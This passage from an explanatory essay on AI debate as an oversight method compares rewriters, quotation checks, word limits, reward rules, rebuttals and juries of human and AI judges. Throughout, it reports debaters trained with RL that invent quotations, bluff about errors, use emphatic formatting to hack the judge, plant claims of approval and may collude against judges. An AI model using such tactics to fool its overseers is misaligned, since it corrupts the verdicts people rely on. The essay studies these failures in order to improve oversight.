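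This method can't distort arguments, because it doesn't rewrite them. But it corrects only for the features that analysts measure, and a debater in training could learn to use others. It can also penalise a model whose answers are longer because they are more complete. And it corrects averages over many votes, whereas debate training needs a reward for each debate. Developers could subtract an estimated length bonus from every reward, but the same number of extra words may be padding in one critique and a counterexample in another.

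### What gets through the rewriter

A rewriter that preserves meaning also preserves false claims. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution and put its claims in bold and capitals. Rewriting the critic's arguments in a uniform style would have removed the bold and capitals but kept the made-up quotations.

Rewriting a debater's argument also doesn't correct selective evidence. If the debater mentions three facts that support its answer and leaves out a fourth that refutes it, the rewritten version will leave out the fourth too, and only the opponent can supply it.

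Misleading framing is harder to deal with, because it may involve no false statement and no heated language. Liu and colleagues illustrate anchoring, one of the tactics in the detective-story experiment, with a speaker who argues that a team is unreliable because it missed its first deadline. The speaker agrees that the team's later improvements deserve consideration, but keeps comparing them with the missed deadline. The paper's definition of anchoring also requires the speaker to keep answering the opponent, so the argument sounds fair.

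Rewriting this argument in plain language would change little. The rewriter could delete remarks about which fact matters most, but honest debaters need to make such remarks too, because sometimes the missed deadline really is the best evidence.

### How a rewriter can do harm

A rewriter can also weaken a sound argument. *CLEAR* (2025), an evaluation of how language models rewrite arguments, warns that they tend to write more positively than people do. This could shift an argument's tone and even turn a case against something into a case for it, though *CLEAR* presents this as a possibility, not a measured result. The risk matters for critics, whose job is to be negative. "The proof does not establish the bound" could become "the proof could establish the bound more clearly", which drops the claim that the proof fails.

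Smaller changes can matter just as much. If a rewriter shortens "at least 10" to "10", or drops "only if the number is positive", it can introduce an error into a correct solution. A rewriter can also help the wrong side by filling in a step that the debater skipped, which makes a guess look like a proof.

A rewriter might cut material as decoration when it actually helps the judge understand. In the Monty Hall debate, Alice's most persuasive move was to ask the judge to imagine 100 doors. The argument for three doors doesn't logically need this example, so a rewriter that kept only the necessary claims might delete it. Alice, the honest debater, would then lose her best way of making a surprising truth believable, while Bob would keep his simple appeal to two doors and one car.

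Debaters could also learn to exploit the rewriter. Their reward depends on the text that reaches the judge, so RL will favour any wording that looks stronger after rewriting. For example, a proposer might write "a reviewer has confirmed this step", and a faithful rewriter would keep it because it is a factual claim, not a matter of tone. The proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic wrote passages in which the judge and critic approved its work. A debater might also address instructions to the rewriter. The model that checks the meaning offers some protection, but it reads the same text and may have the same weaknesses.

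### Checking quotations against the source

A simple program can check whether a quotation is exact, and a debater's rhetoric can't change the result. Khan and colleagues used one in their debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. The debater put quotation tags around a passage, and the program searched the story for it. The program marked the quotation as verified if it found an exact match and as unverified if it didn't. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

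Khan and colleagues then tried three versions of the debate, with arguments only, quotations only, or both. The AI judge was least accurate with arguments only, because debaters defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was much more accurate with quotations only than with both. So although debaters could use their own words to explain the evidence, on balance those words helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues kept both in their main experiment because that is more natural for human readers.

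The check also affected which debaters won. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. When judges reward checked evidence, pressure to win can push debaters to find it.

Removing bad quotations is safer than labelling them. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed quotations labelled as unverified, despite instructions not to. A stricter program could delete any quotation that doesn't match the source text, or reject the whole speech.

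A genuine quotation can still mislead. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided the ones that didn't. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passages, but has to find them first. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations (some debates had more than one problem). A rule that favours quotable evidence puts such answers at a disadvantage.

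The same check could work on critiques of mathematics, because a program could compare the critic's quotations with the proposer's solution. It could have caught the quotations that the critic invented in front of the weakened judge, but Kenton and colleagues gave the players and the judge no tools. In the shop example, the check would remove the quotation "the two changes cancel out", but the critic might then write, without quotation marks, that the proposer assumes this. Developers could prevent this by requiring an exact quotation for every statement about what the solution says.

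The check helps little without a trusted source. Khan and colleagues say that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct. They suggest that debates in other fields could use other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics and experimental data in physics.

Kenton and colleagues restricted evidence in another way. Their judge could accept standard undergraduate results without proof, but had to reject any solution that relied on a more advanced theorem without proving it in full, because the proposer might cite a theorem that doesn't exist. The rule also penalises a proposer who cites a real theorem correctly. The judge decides which results count as advanced, so the rule can fail if the judge classifies a result wrongly.

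### Numbered steps and stated confidence

Numbered steps should help a judge who can check small claims but gets lost in a long argument. Kenton and colleagues tested this on a proposer trained without a critic. The proposer had to write its visible solution in numbered steps of limited length, and it lost reward for breaking the format.

With the numbered format, accuracy rose more slowly than with ordinary solutions, reached a lower peak and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suggest that following the format took up some of the model's capacity for mathematics, but they didn't examine these solutions in detail. Numbering the steps also doesn't correct any errors in them, and it may make a flawed solution more convincing to a judge.

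This is good evidence that numbered steps can't replace an opponent. It is weaker evidence about numbered steps in a debate, where a critic could point to step 4 and the judge could concentrate on it. If the proposer did worse because it had to follow the format, developers could let it write freely and have another model number the steps afterwards. That would avoid the problem but bring back the risks of a rewriter.

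Requiring debaters to state their confidence as a number would replace words like "irrefutable". Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that debaters say how sure they are of each point, so that an opponent could attack exaggeration. But if exaggeration isn't penalized, a debater can write "99% certain" in every debate, and the judge may find a precise number more convincing than an adjective.

A scoring rule can penalize exaggeration. Under the Brier score that Guan and Hou used, where lower is better, a critic scores about 0.98 for a wrong answer given with 99% confidence, but 0.36 for one given with 60% confidence. But calculating the score requires the correct answers, which developers don't know for the questions that debate is meant for. They could measure a critic's record on questions with known answers and show it to the judge. If the critic had been right in only half the cases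 where its stated confidence was 99%, the judge would know to discount its claims. This works only if the critic's stated confidence is equally reliable on questions that nobody can check.

### How short should a critique be?

Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments because their AI judge favored longer ones. In a tournament on 291 questions, they asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and the longer arguments earned higher ratings even when they were of lower quality. Models also don't follow word counts exactly, and one sometimes wrote 70 words too many. The researchers settled on asking for 100 words and discarding any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

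Human judges seemed less sensitive to length. One of Khan and colleagues' preliminary experiments compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with ones of 300 to 350. In this and all their other experiments with human judges and strong debaters, judges were 86% to 92% accurate in debates where they asked no questions. In the survey, 56% of judges said that longer arguments were easier to judge, and 38% saw no difference. A limit chosen to suit an AI judge may therefore keep useful explanation from a human judge.

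In training, length had a much larger effect. In the runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to the judge's preference for length. They also point out that the critic has a natural advantage because it sees the solution first and can tailor its attack.

They then told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The same kind of limit applied to the proposer's replies in longer debates, but not to its opening solution. Both players could still reason privately at any length, so the critic could search the whole solution for mistakes before writing its critique.

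All three limits stabilised training, and the proposer reached a similar peak accuracy under each. At 150 words, however, the critic became more aggressive, used more bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debates. The proposer's accuracy held steady, but the critic's behaviour suggests that 150 words was close to the most this judge could handle.

The right limit probably depends on the judge. Even a short limit didn't protect the weakened Gemini judge from invented quotations, and a misleading claim can be as short as "The proposer misread the problem."

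A word limit also doesn't limit the number of accusations. Suppose the critic and the proposer each have 100 words. If the critic makes five false accusations of 20 words each, and the proposer needs 40 words to answer each one, the proposer can answer only two in full. Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to present a single error that changed the answer. In the two published debates described earlier, the critic followed that wording and introduced both its valid objection and its bluff as "the single, outcome-changing error", so the wording didn't indicate whether the error was real.

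### What short critiques leave out

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that word limits can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake clearly enough. The judge may then accept wrong solutions that a longer critique would have exposed, and training would reward the proposer for subtle mistakes.

The published critique with the valid objection shows how much work a short critique can leave to the judge. The problem involved three positive numbers whose product was 1, and the proposer assumed that their sum could be as low as about 3.62. In roughly 70 words, the critic said this was impossible but didn't prove it, so the judge had to work out why. A sum that low would require all three numbers to be equal, but then each would have to be 1 and their sum would be 3.

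That reason fits in a sentence, and this judge could find it. Many mistakes take longer to explain, and the weakened judge had fewer than 50 words for its whole response and no room to reason. To a judge like that, a true objection without a proof looks much like a false one. So a short limit works best when the judge can complete the critic's argument alone, but a judge who can do that needs less help.

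### What each restriction buys

| Restriction | What it can remove | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewriting | Emphasis, layout, padding | False claims, selective evidence, framing | Lost qualifications and examples; another model to exploit |
| Checked quotations | Invented quotations | Selective quotation, false paraphrase | Harder to defend answers that no passage proves |
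| Numbered steps | Sprawling arguments | False steps | Lower accuracy in the one test, which had no critic |
| Stated confidence | Vague claims of certainty | Exaggerated numbers | Needs a way to penalise exaggeration |
| Word limits | The advantage of sheer length | Short bluffs, heated language | Less explanation of subtle mistakes |

Where a trusted source exists, having a program check quotations offers the most benefit for the least burden, because it hinders honest debaters little and debaters can't argue with the program. Word limits have the strongest evidence from actual training, but that evidence comes from mathematics problems and one family of models. The case for rewriting arguments in plain language is weaker, because the measurements come from reasoning traces, not from debaters trained to get past a rewriter.

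Rewriting critiques might still make the strict word limit unnecessary. Developers could let the critic write at any length, have a rewriter remove the padding and emphasis, and see whether the critic still won almost every debate. If it stopped winning, the judge had mainly been responding to style, and longer critiques might be safe. If it kept winning, the problem would be the number or content of its accusations, and developers would need another way to discourage false ones.

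## Can other turn orders and rewards make honest argument pay?

Word limits make a bluff less effective, but they don't give the critic a reason to stop bluffing. In both mathematics studies, the critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the proposer's answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge rejects a correct answer 5% of the time when the critic admits it is correct and 30% of the time when the critic invents a flaw. The critic then earns an average reward of 0.05 for honesty and 0.30 for bluffing, so training will teach it to attack correct answers too.

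A critic that found no mistake could be honest without conceding, by pointing the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their critic to do this, but the trained critic still quibbled and bluffed.

### The value of the last word

A critic that speaks last can make claims that nobody answers. Suppose a reply from the proposer cuts a bluff's chance of success from 30% to 15% but doesn't weaken a valid objection. A critic with two speeches then gains by saving a bluff for the second, but not by delaying a valid objection. The Qwen critic saved its bluff this way when it first agreed with a solution and then condemned it.

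American policy debate, a school and university competition, has rules to prevent this. *suggestions for improving debate protocols in ai safety*, a 2026 forum post by a former competitor, recommends borrowing two of them. The first bars speakers from introducing new arguments in the closing speeches, and the second lets the side that has to prove its claim speak both first and last.

In the comments, Ethan Elasky, another former debater and a co-author of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggests a similar ban on late arguments, which the judge would have to enforce. He also suggests simultaneous speeches, so that neither debater sees what the other is about to say. Simultaneous speeches alone don't solve the problem, because the critic can still save its bluff for the final statement, where it is worth 0.30. With both rules, the critic has to bluff early, so the proposer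 can reply and the bluff is worth 0.15, which is still more than the 0.05 for admitting that the answer is correct.

Elasky's other suggestion comes from a 2020 proposal by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Either debater can give up some reward for another round, and if both want one, the debater who gives up the reward is chosen at random. If a round requires giving up 0.10, a proposer with a correct answer would request one to rebut a last-minute bluff, since the reply is worth 0.15. A proposer with a wrong answer would not request one to respond to a valid objection, because the reply would gain it nothing.

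*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used simultaneous speeches in training, but it also assigned the debaters' sides and hid the story from the judge. It therefore doesn't show whether simultaneous speeches would restrain a critic that is rewarded only for rejections. The ban on late arguments and the paid rounds are still only proposals for AI debaters.

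A ban on late arguments also has a drawback if each side must set out its whole case at the start. Elasky notes that such debates can settle only a more limited class of problems. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, Alice had to write out only the part of her argument that Bob disputed. Another commenter, the champion debater David Africa, warns that extra roles and rules could weaken self-play and make it harder to analyse. He adds that human debaters also learn to exploit their judges, for example by speaking very fast or misusing phrases such as "structural reasons".

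### What each reward encourages

The next table extends the example to wrong answers. If the critic agrees with a wrong answer, the judge rejects it 20% of the time. If the critic attacks it, she rejects it 90% of the time when the mistake is clear and 40% when it is subtle. Each cell shows the critic's expected reward for agreeing, then for attacking.

| Rule | Correct answer | Clear mistake | Subtle mistake | How far researchers have tried it |
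|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only for rejections | 0.05 / 0.30 | 0.20 / 0.90 | 0.20 / 0.40 | Full training runs |
| Same reward, simultaneous final statements, no late arguments | 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.90 | 0.20 / 0.40 | Proposed in this form |
| Critic may agree, with reward if the verdict matches its position | 0.95 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.40 | Untrained critics that may agree |
| Critic may settle for a draw worth 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.40 | Preliminary training with draws |
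| Critic loses 0.50 if the judge finds its attack spurious | 0.05 / −0.05 | 0.20 / 0.85 | 0.20 / 0.10 | Proposed |

Under the last three rules, the critic gets the highest reward by being honest about correct answers and clear mistakes. But it gets more reward for keeping quiet about subtle mistakes, because it is hard to convince the judge of them. The original rule encourages bluffing, but it always gives the critic a reason to object when an answer is wrong.

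Elasky says in his comment that letting the critic concede makes no sense unless it is rewarded for doing so. Rewarding it for matching the judge's verdict would give it a reason to concede. But the proposer and critic would then both be rewarded when the critic endorses a subtle mistake and the judge accepts it. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that debaters with a shared interest could agree on a lie. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the critic was free to agree, it mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, even without training.

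Draws can weaken the proposer's incentive to be right. In the example, the critic accepts a draw whether the answer is correct or has a subtle mistake, so the proposer earns 0.50 either way and gains nothing by fixing the mistake. Under the original rule, the proposer would earn 0.70 for the correct answer and 0.60 for the one with the subtle mistake.

This may be one reason why, in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, allowing draws did no better than having no critic. They took this result, and a similar one with a fixed critic, as evidence that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. But the result with draws isn't evidence for that, since a critic can keep learning when draws are possible.

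Penalising spurious critiques requires someone to decide which ones are spurious, and the proposer has a reason to call them all spurious. Under the table's assumptions, the judge decides and penalises every attack that fails to persuade her, so a critic also loses reward for a valid objection that the judge can't follow. Even a well-designed reward may not teach the intended behaviour, as Guan and Hou found with the prover-estimator game.

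### Do instructions hold up against the reward?

Instructions are easier to change than rewards, but training can override them. Kenton and colleagues told the "Honest Broker" critic that misleading the judge would be a failure, and training still overrode that instruction.

The same thing happened when they told the proposer to be dishonest. They instructed it to solve the problem correctly in its private reasoning, then hide a subtle mistake, such as a wrong sign, in the solution it showed the judge and give a wrong final answer.

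At first, accuracy was much lower than usual. The proposer made unexplained leaps, and once wrote in its visible solution, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, it began to ignore the instruction to answer incorrectly and solved the problems correctly. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions. This was probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than convincing the judge of a wrong answer.

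Proposers trained without a critic also recovered, so the recovery is mainly evidence that the judge's verdicts were good enough to reward correct answers. With the standard judge, the critic kept the verdicts reliable for longer, as usual. Without a critic, the proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, then began to hack the judge.

In another run with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told both players to mislead, so the critic had to defend wrong answers and attack correct ones. At first it made vague complaints, missed obvious errors and sometimes accepted faulty mathematics. Later it claimed arithmetic errors that did not exist and often convinced the judge. Training did not correct this, probably because the critic was still rewarded when the judge rejected an answer, even a correct one. The verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak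 accuracy was about the same as in debates with ordinary instructions.

Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a fairly mild test. A model that has learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one told to deceive.

### A critic rewarded for the truth

The critic might have bluffed because it couldn't tell which solutions were wrong. To find out, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train critics on solutions from a fixed Gemini 2.5 Flash model. They rewarded one critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. They rewarded another when the judge reached the right verdict after reading the critic's response, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as expose wrong ones.

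The first critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, even on held-out problems, while the second improved only slowly. The same model can therefore learn to recognise a wrong solution much more easily than it can learn to convince this judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may tend to keep its first opinion.

The judge's task may also be part of the problem. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. So even after accepting an objection, the judge might have to work out the answer on its own, which is harder than checking one step.

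The second critic was rewarded only when the judge was right, which is the incentive that the alternative rewards in the table try to approximate. Better incentives alone may therefore do little with a judge like this one. Developers also couldn't train either critic this way on questions without known answers.

### Do more rounds help?

If the proposer can reply, the judge can hear why a spurious critique is wrong. Three 2026 studies measured the effect of adding rebuttals, and their results differed.

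| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment | Elasky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Trained with RL | Selected by best-of-N | Neither trained nor selected |
| Critic | Earns reward for rejections | Must attack every answer | May agree |
| Rebuttal | Proposer speaks last | Proposer speaks last | Both speak simultaneously |
| Main measure | Judge's MCC and proposer's accuracy | Accuracy of selected answers | Judge's verdicts |
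| Effect of rebuttals | Helped the weakened judge, not the standard one | Helped on programs and puzzles, hurt on formal proofs | No measurable effect |

A reply improved the verdicts of the judge that Kenton and colleagues had weakened. It also brought the proposer's accuracy close to its level with the standard judge and no reply. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but declined at a similar rate, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from a reply.

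The debaters did not become more honest when the proposer could reply. The critic still bluffed, and the proposer answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had in the shorter debates.

Arcadia Alignment found that deeper debates made judge hacking less likely. A reply raised accuracy on the programming problems beyond what a critique alone achieved, and replies also helped on the grid puzzles. The team checked whether the benefit came only from generating more text by letting proposers think for as long as the longest full debate, but debate still did better on programs and puzzles.

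On formal proofs, the reply made the judge approve more answers but lowered accuracy, and extra thinking helped more than debate. The judge may not have been able to tell whether a proof would pass the Lean checker. If so, a confident defence could persuade it whether or not the proof was valid.

Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with ones that ended after the critic's opening. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with or without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. In the other two pairs, rebuttals seemed to make the judge check more. gpt-oss did some checking of its own in 31% of its correct verdicts with rebuttals and 16% without, and the small Qwen judge did so in 53% with rebuttals and 25% without. Neither judge's score improved. Elasky and colleagues stress that they measured only verdicts, and that rebuttals might still be useful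 in training.

The critics' behaviour could explain much of the disagreement. Elasky's critics could agree with correct answers and seldom invented objections, so proposers had few false objections to answer. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede and turned off the critic's private reasoning to save money. The critic often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. Kenton's critic had learned to bluff. The proposers in the Arcadia and Kenton studies therefore had more false claims to correct than Elasky's did.

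The strength of the judge probably matters too. Kenton's standard judge worked through solutions itself, as did the judges in the three pairs where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped. None of these judges benefited from rebuttals. The weakened judge was much less able to check a critique and had more to gain from a reply. But when Arcadia Alignment let one judge reason before its verdict on the programming problems, the conclusions about debate barely changed, so the ability to reason can't be the whole explanation.

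The two studies that found a benefit also gave the proposer the last word, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from the extra speech or only from the change in who spoke last. In the Qwen study's long debate, the critic answered the proposer's reply, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A fairer test would train debaters with the same weak judge and number of speeches, changing only who speaks last.

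## Can trained judges and juries resist persuasion?

Rules for debaters work only if the judge can tell a bluff from a valid objection at least some of the time. Developers can try to improve the judging by training the judge, using a stronger one, or having several judges vote.

### Training on debates with known answers

A judge can practise on questions whose answers the developers already know:

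1. Two debaters argue over a question, and one of them defends a wrong answer.
2. The judge reads the debate and says how likely each answer is to be right.
3. Developers compare her verdict with the known answer. For an AI judge, training then raises the probability it gives to the right answer. A human judge sees the answer and the argument she missed.
4. Developers test the judge on new questions, against debaters who use tactics she has not met.

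The last step is necessary because a judge can improve on practice debates without getting better at weighing arguments. If the honest debaters in those debates quote more than the dishonest ones, she may learn to side with whoever quotes more, which stops working once dishonest debaters start quoting more too.

In a hypothetical example, a judge accepts 40% of wrong answers when debaters pad their speeches and 30% when they invent quotations, so the debaters learn to pad. After developers train the judge on these debates, she accepts only 10% of padded wrong answers, an improvement of 30 points against a familiar tactic. But when the debaters train against the improved judge, they switch to inventing quotations, and she still accepts 30% of those wrong answers, so her improvement against debaters who adapt is only 10 points.

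Developers can repeat the process by training the judge on invented quotations, then on whatever trick debaters find next. This helps if each new trick is harder to find or less effective than the last. Every round also requires questions with known answers, so the judge would never practice on a trick that works only on questions nobody can check.

Radhakrishnan gained 4.6 points by training the judge along with the debaters, but this single overall figure does not show how much of the gain would remain against a new tactic. Teaching a judge to reason before scoring does not reliably protect it either. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, a made-up policy fooled such a judge, though no opponent was there to challenge it.

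Training can also make a judge more suspicious without making her better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *Can we trust the judge?*, an online research proposal, suggests analysing judges with signal detection theory, which separates these two effects. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. After a course on rhetorical tricks, she accepts 60% and 20%. She now accepts half as many incorrect answers, but if she sees equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, her accuracy is 70% both before and after the course. The proposal also recommends building known human biases into the debaters' training, so that developers discover which ones a debater can exploit.

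### Teaching people to judge

Simple instructions might prevent some human mistakes. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that their judges got wrong. In 25% of them, the judge had stopped the debate after one round. In 17%, the judge had misread the question, and in 8%, the judge had ended the debate immediately after changing her mind. They suggest requiring judges to continue for at least one more round after the first round or a change of mind, or paying them more for correct verdicts. They attributed only 8% of the mistakes to rhetoric and style, so a rule about when to stop might have helped more than a lesson on rhetoric. But their debaters were people, and a model trained on thousands of verdicts might use rhetoric much more.

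It is unclear whether teaching judges about rhetoric would help them resist it. In the detective-story experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, judges who recognised which side was using a tactic sided with it less often. Spotting the tactic may have protected them, or people who already disbelieve a speaker may be more likely to accuse that speaker of trickery. An experiment could settle this by teaching half the judges about some tactics and then testing all of them on others.

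*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several related questions as open. One is whether giving people more time to reflect improves training enough to make up for collecting fewer verdicts. Another is whether AI models give off signals similar to the surface features, such as tone and confidence, that people can use to judge an expert's trustworthiness. If a judge relied on such signals during debate training, debaters would have an incentive to learn to fake them.

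### Would a stronger judge make fewer mistakes?

A stronger judge can check more of the argument. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, more capable judges were more likely to treat a criticism as something to verify, whereas weaker ones tended to take the critic's word for it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which compared debates across many models, suggests that an agent specialised in oversight may remain effective even against extremely persuasive debaters. However, the paper assumes that the two sides really oppose each other, and it warns that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge.

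Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided incorrectly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. A judge better at logic would probably have decided many of these correctly.

The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting them in a way that suited its answer. In two more debates, it got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. The honest debater argued poorly in another two, one involved a logical error, and one could not be settled without outside information. Greater intelligence would not make an ambiguous question clear, so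 developers would have to fix the wording before the debate or let the judge ask what it means.

Judges may also need a minimum level of ability. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven AI judges each oversaw a tournament between the same four debaters. Six judges ranked the debaters in the same order, while the weakest, Mistral 7B, could not tell them apart. However, judges can agree on who debates best and still get the questions wrong, especially if they like the same style.

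Even a strong judge misses errors on problems that are too hard for it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to look for shortcuts in solutions to difficult science problems. For example, a model might find a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, skipping the analysis the problem was meant to test. The judges mostly erred by missing shortcuts, particularly on problems beyond their ability. Debate is meant for such problems, so developers can't always rely on having a strong enough judge. A critic could point out the shortcut, but the judge would still have to recognise that the objection was valid.

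### The arithmetic of juries

Adding judges could help even if none of them is stronger. Suppose three judges vote independently and each is right 70% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time (0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352), and larger juries widen the difference between the two cases.

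| Number of judges | Majority right when each judge is right 70% of the time | Majority right when each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 7 | 87% | 29% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

A debater that can choose the subject can make a jury less accurate than a single judge. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on nine questions out of ten and 40% of the time on the tenth. A jury of three is then right 74% of the time, compared with 67% for a single judge. But if trained debaters steer more than about 64% of debates towards the harder kind of question, the jury does worse than a single judge.

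Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the AI Security Institute, proposed debate by jury in his 2026 talk as a partial remedy for this kind of steering. He argues that juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify an error when the jurors share a bias.

Jurors with different blind spots show why this condition matters. Suppose three jurors each have a different weak subject. Each is right only 40% of the time on her weak subject and 70% of the time on the other two jurors' weak subjects. Whichever of these subjects a debater chooses, two jurors are still fairly reliable. The majority is right with probability 0.7² + 0.4 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.658, or about 66%, so honest debaters usually win. If all three had the same weak subject, the majority would be right on it only about 35% of the time.

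A jury has no protection against mistakes that all its judges make. Irving's protocol, in which the critic may overrule a limited share of the judge's answers, is meant to withstand such mistakes.

### Do AI judges make different mistakes?

Developers can easily ask several AI models for a verdict, but the models may have learned from much the same text. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, gives a formula for how correlation limits a panel. If each of *K* judges errs with probability *ε*, and *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the panel's error scales as

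*ε*(1 − *ε*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*.

Nine judges reduce the variance to a ninth of one judge's when *ρ* is 0, but only to about half when *ρ* is 0.44, so at that correlation they are worth about two independent judges. A panel of any size with the same correlation is worth at most 1/0.44, or about 2.3, independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, developed a way to measure how much information panels of AI models provide, and found that a panel of nine had about two effective votes.

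Panels of AI judges have often added little accuracy. The best three-judge jury in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. When the judges debated, no panel did as well as its strongest member alone.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a specialised judging model, Jev, with several general language models. It examined 83 cases in which Jev was confidently wrong and every stronger language model had given a verdict. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three of those stronger models was the same wrong answer. The answer key might be wrong in some of these cases, but a debater would benefit from any real error that all four judges shared. No jury clearly beat the best single judge on any of the seven sets of ratings.

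Choosing the jurors for each case doesn't remove the problem. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) selected its jury by predicting which AI judges would be reliable on a given text. The jury did well when predicted reliability was high, but struggled when even its best members did. Its verdicts on whether a text was supported by its source also became less reliable as the text became longer and more complex. A debater could easily make a text longer and more complex unless the rules limited this.

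Disagreement alone does not make a panel useful. The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) was told to ignore speaking style, but it was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, and the researchers considered it too unreliable to use for their main findings. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, three judges reviewed the same 300 solutions; Gemini flagged 26.4% of them, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. The researchers took a majority vote so that GPT-5.2's stricter reading of the rules would not decide the result. But Gemini and Claude agreed closely (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and whenever they agreed, the third vote made no difference, so an argument that fooled both would fool the jury.

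### Juries of people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests Voudouris's proposal most directly. In the study, 216 people each judged a debate alone. For the voting test, the researchers afterwards sorted them into 72 juries of three people who had read the same debate. In half the juries, most members had started with a false general belief about the topic.

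The researchers used both majority voting, which counts every vote equally, and weighted voting, which counts each vote in proportion to the juror's confidence. Under weighted voting, if two jurors choose the false statement with confidence 40 each and one chooses the true statement with confidence 90, the true statement wins by 90 to 80.

Debate raised the accuracy of majority votes from 43.1% to 62.5% and of weighted votes from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). The same 216 people improved by 13 points as individuals, so voting increased the benefit of debate by six or seven points. Weighting the votes made little difference. After debate, weighted votes were correct in 47 groups and majority votes in 45.

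These tests compare the same juries before and after the debate, so they do not show that a jury is better than a single judge. People in the single-judge experiment were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, and with samples this small, the difference from the juries' 65.3% could easily be due to chance.

Weighted voting raised accuracy from 19.4% to 44.4% in juries where most members started with a false belief, though this gain was not significant on its own. Because these juries were still wrong more often than right, a debater would be rewarded more for defending the falsehood on such questions, even with three jurors.

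Talking to one another did not make the human jurors more accurate. In a separate condition, groups of two to four people discussed their verdicts for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Other people each held a discussion with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant increase.

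### Juries of AI models

For AI juries, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into each model's instructions, as they had for single AI judges. Some juries were made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. For others, the researchers drew each juror at random from five models and gave it a demographic persona. The table gives the main results for juries of people and of AI models, with *p*-values corrected for multiple tests.

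| Jury | Stage | Accuracy | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | Debate | 43.1% → 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Three people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% → 65.3% | 0.028 |
| Three copies of Claude, majority vote | Debate | 50.5% → 53.8% | 1.0 |
| Three copies of Claude, weighted vote | Debate | 52.5% → 55.3% | 1.0 |
| Three copies of Claude, told to reach agreement | Discussion | 49.0% → 44.0% | 0.022 |
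| Seven copies of Claude, free to disagree | Discussion | 50.9% → 48.1% | 0.13 |
| Seven jurors from different models, free to disagree | Discussion | 58.3% → 64.3% | 0.006 |

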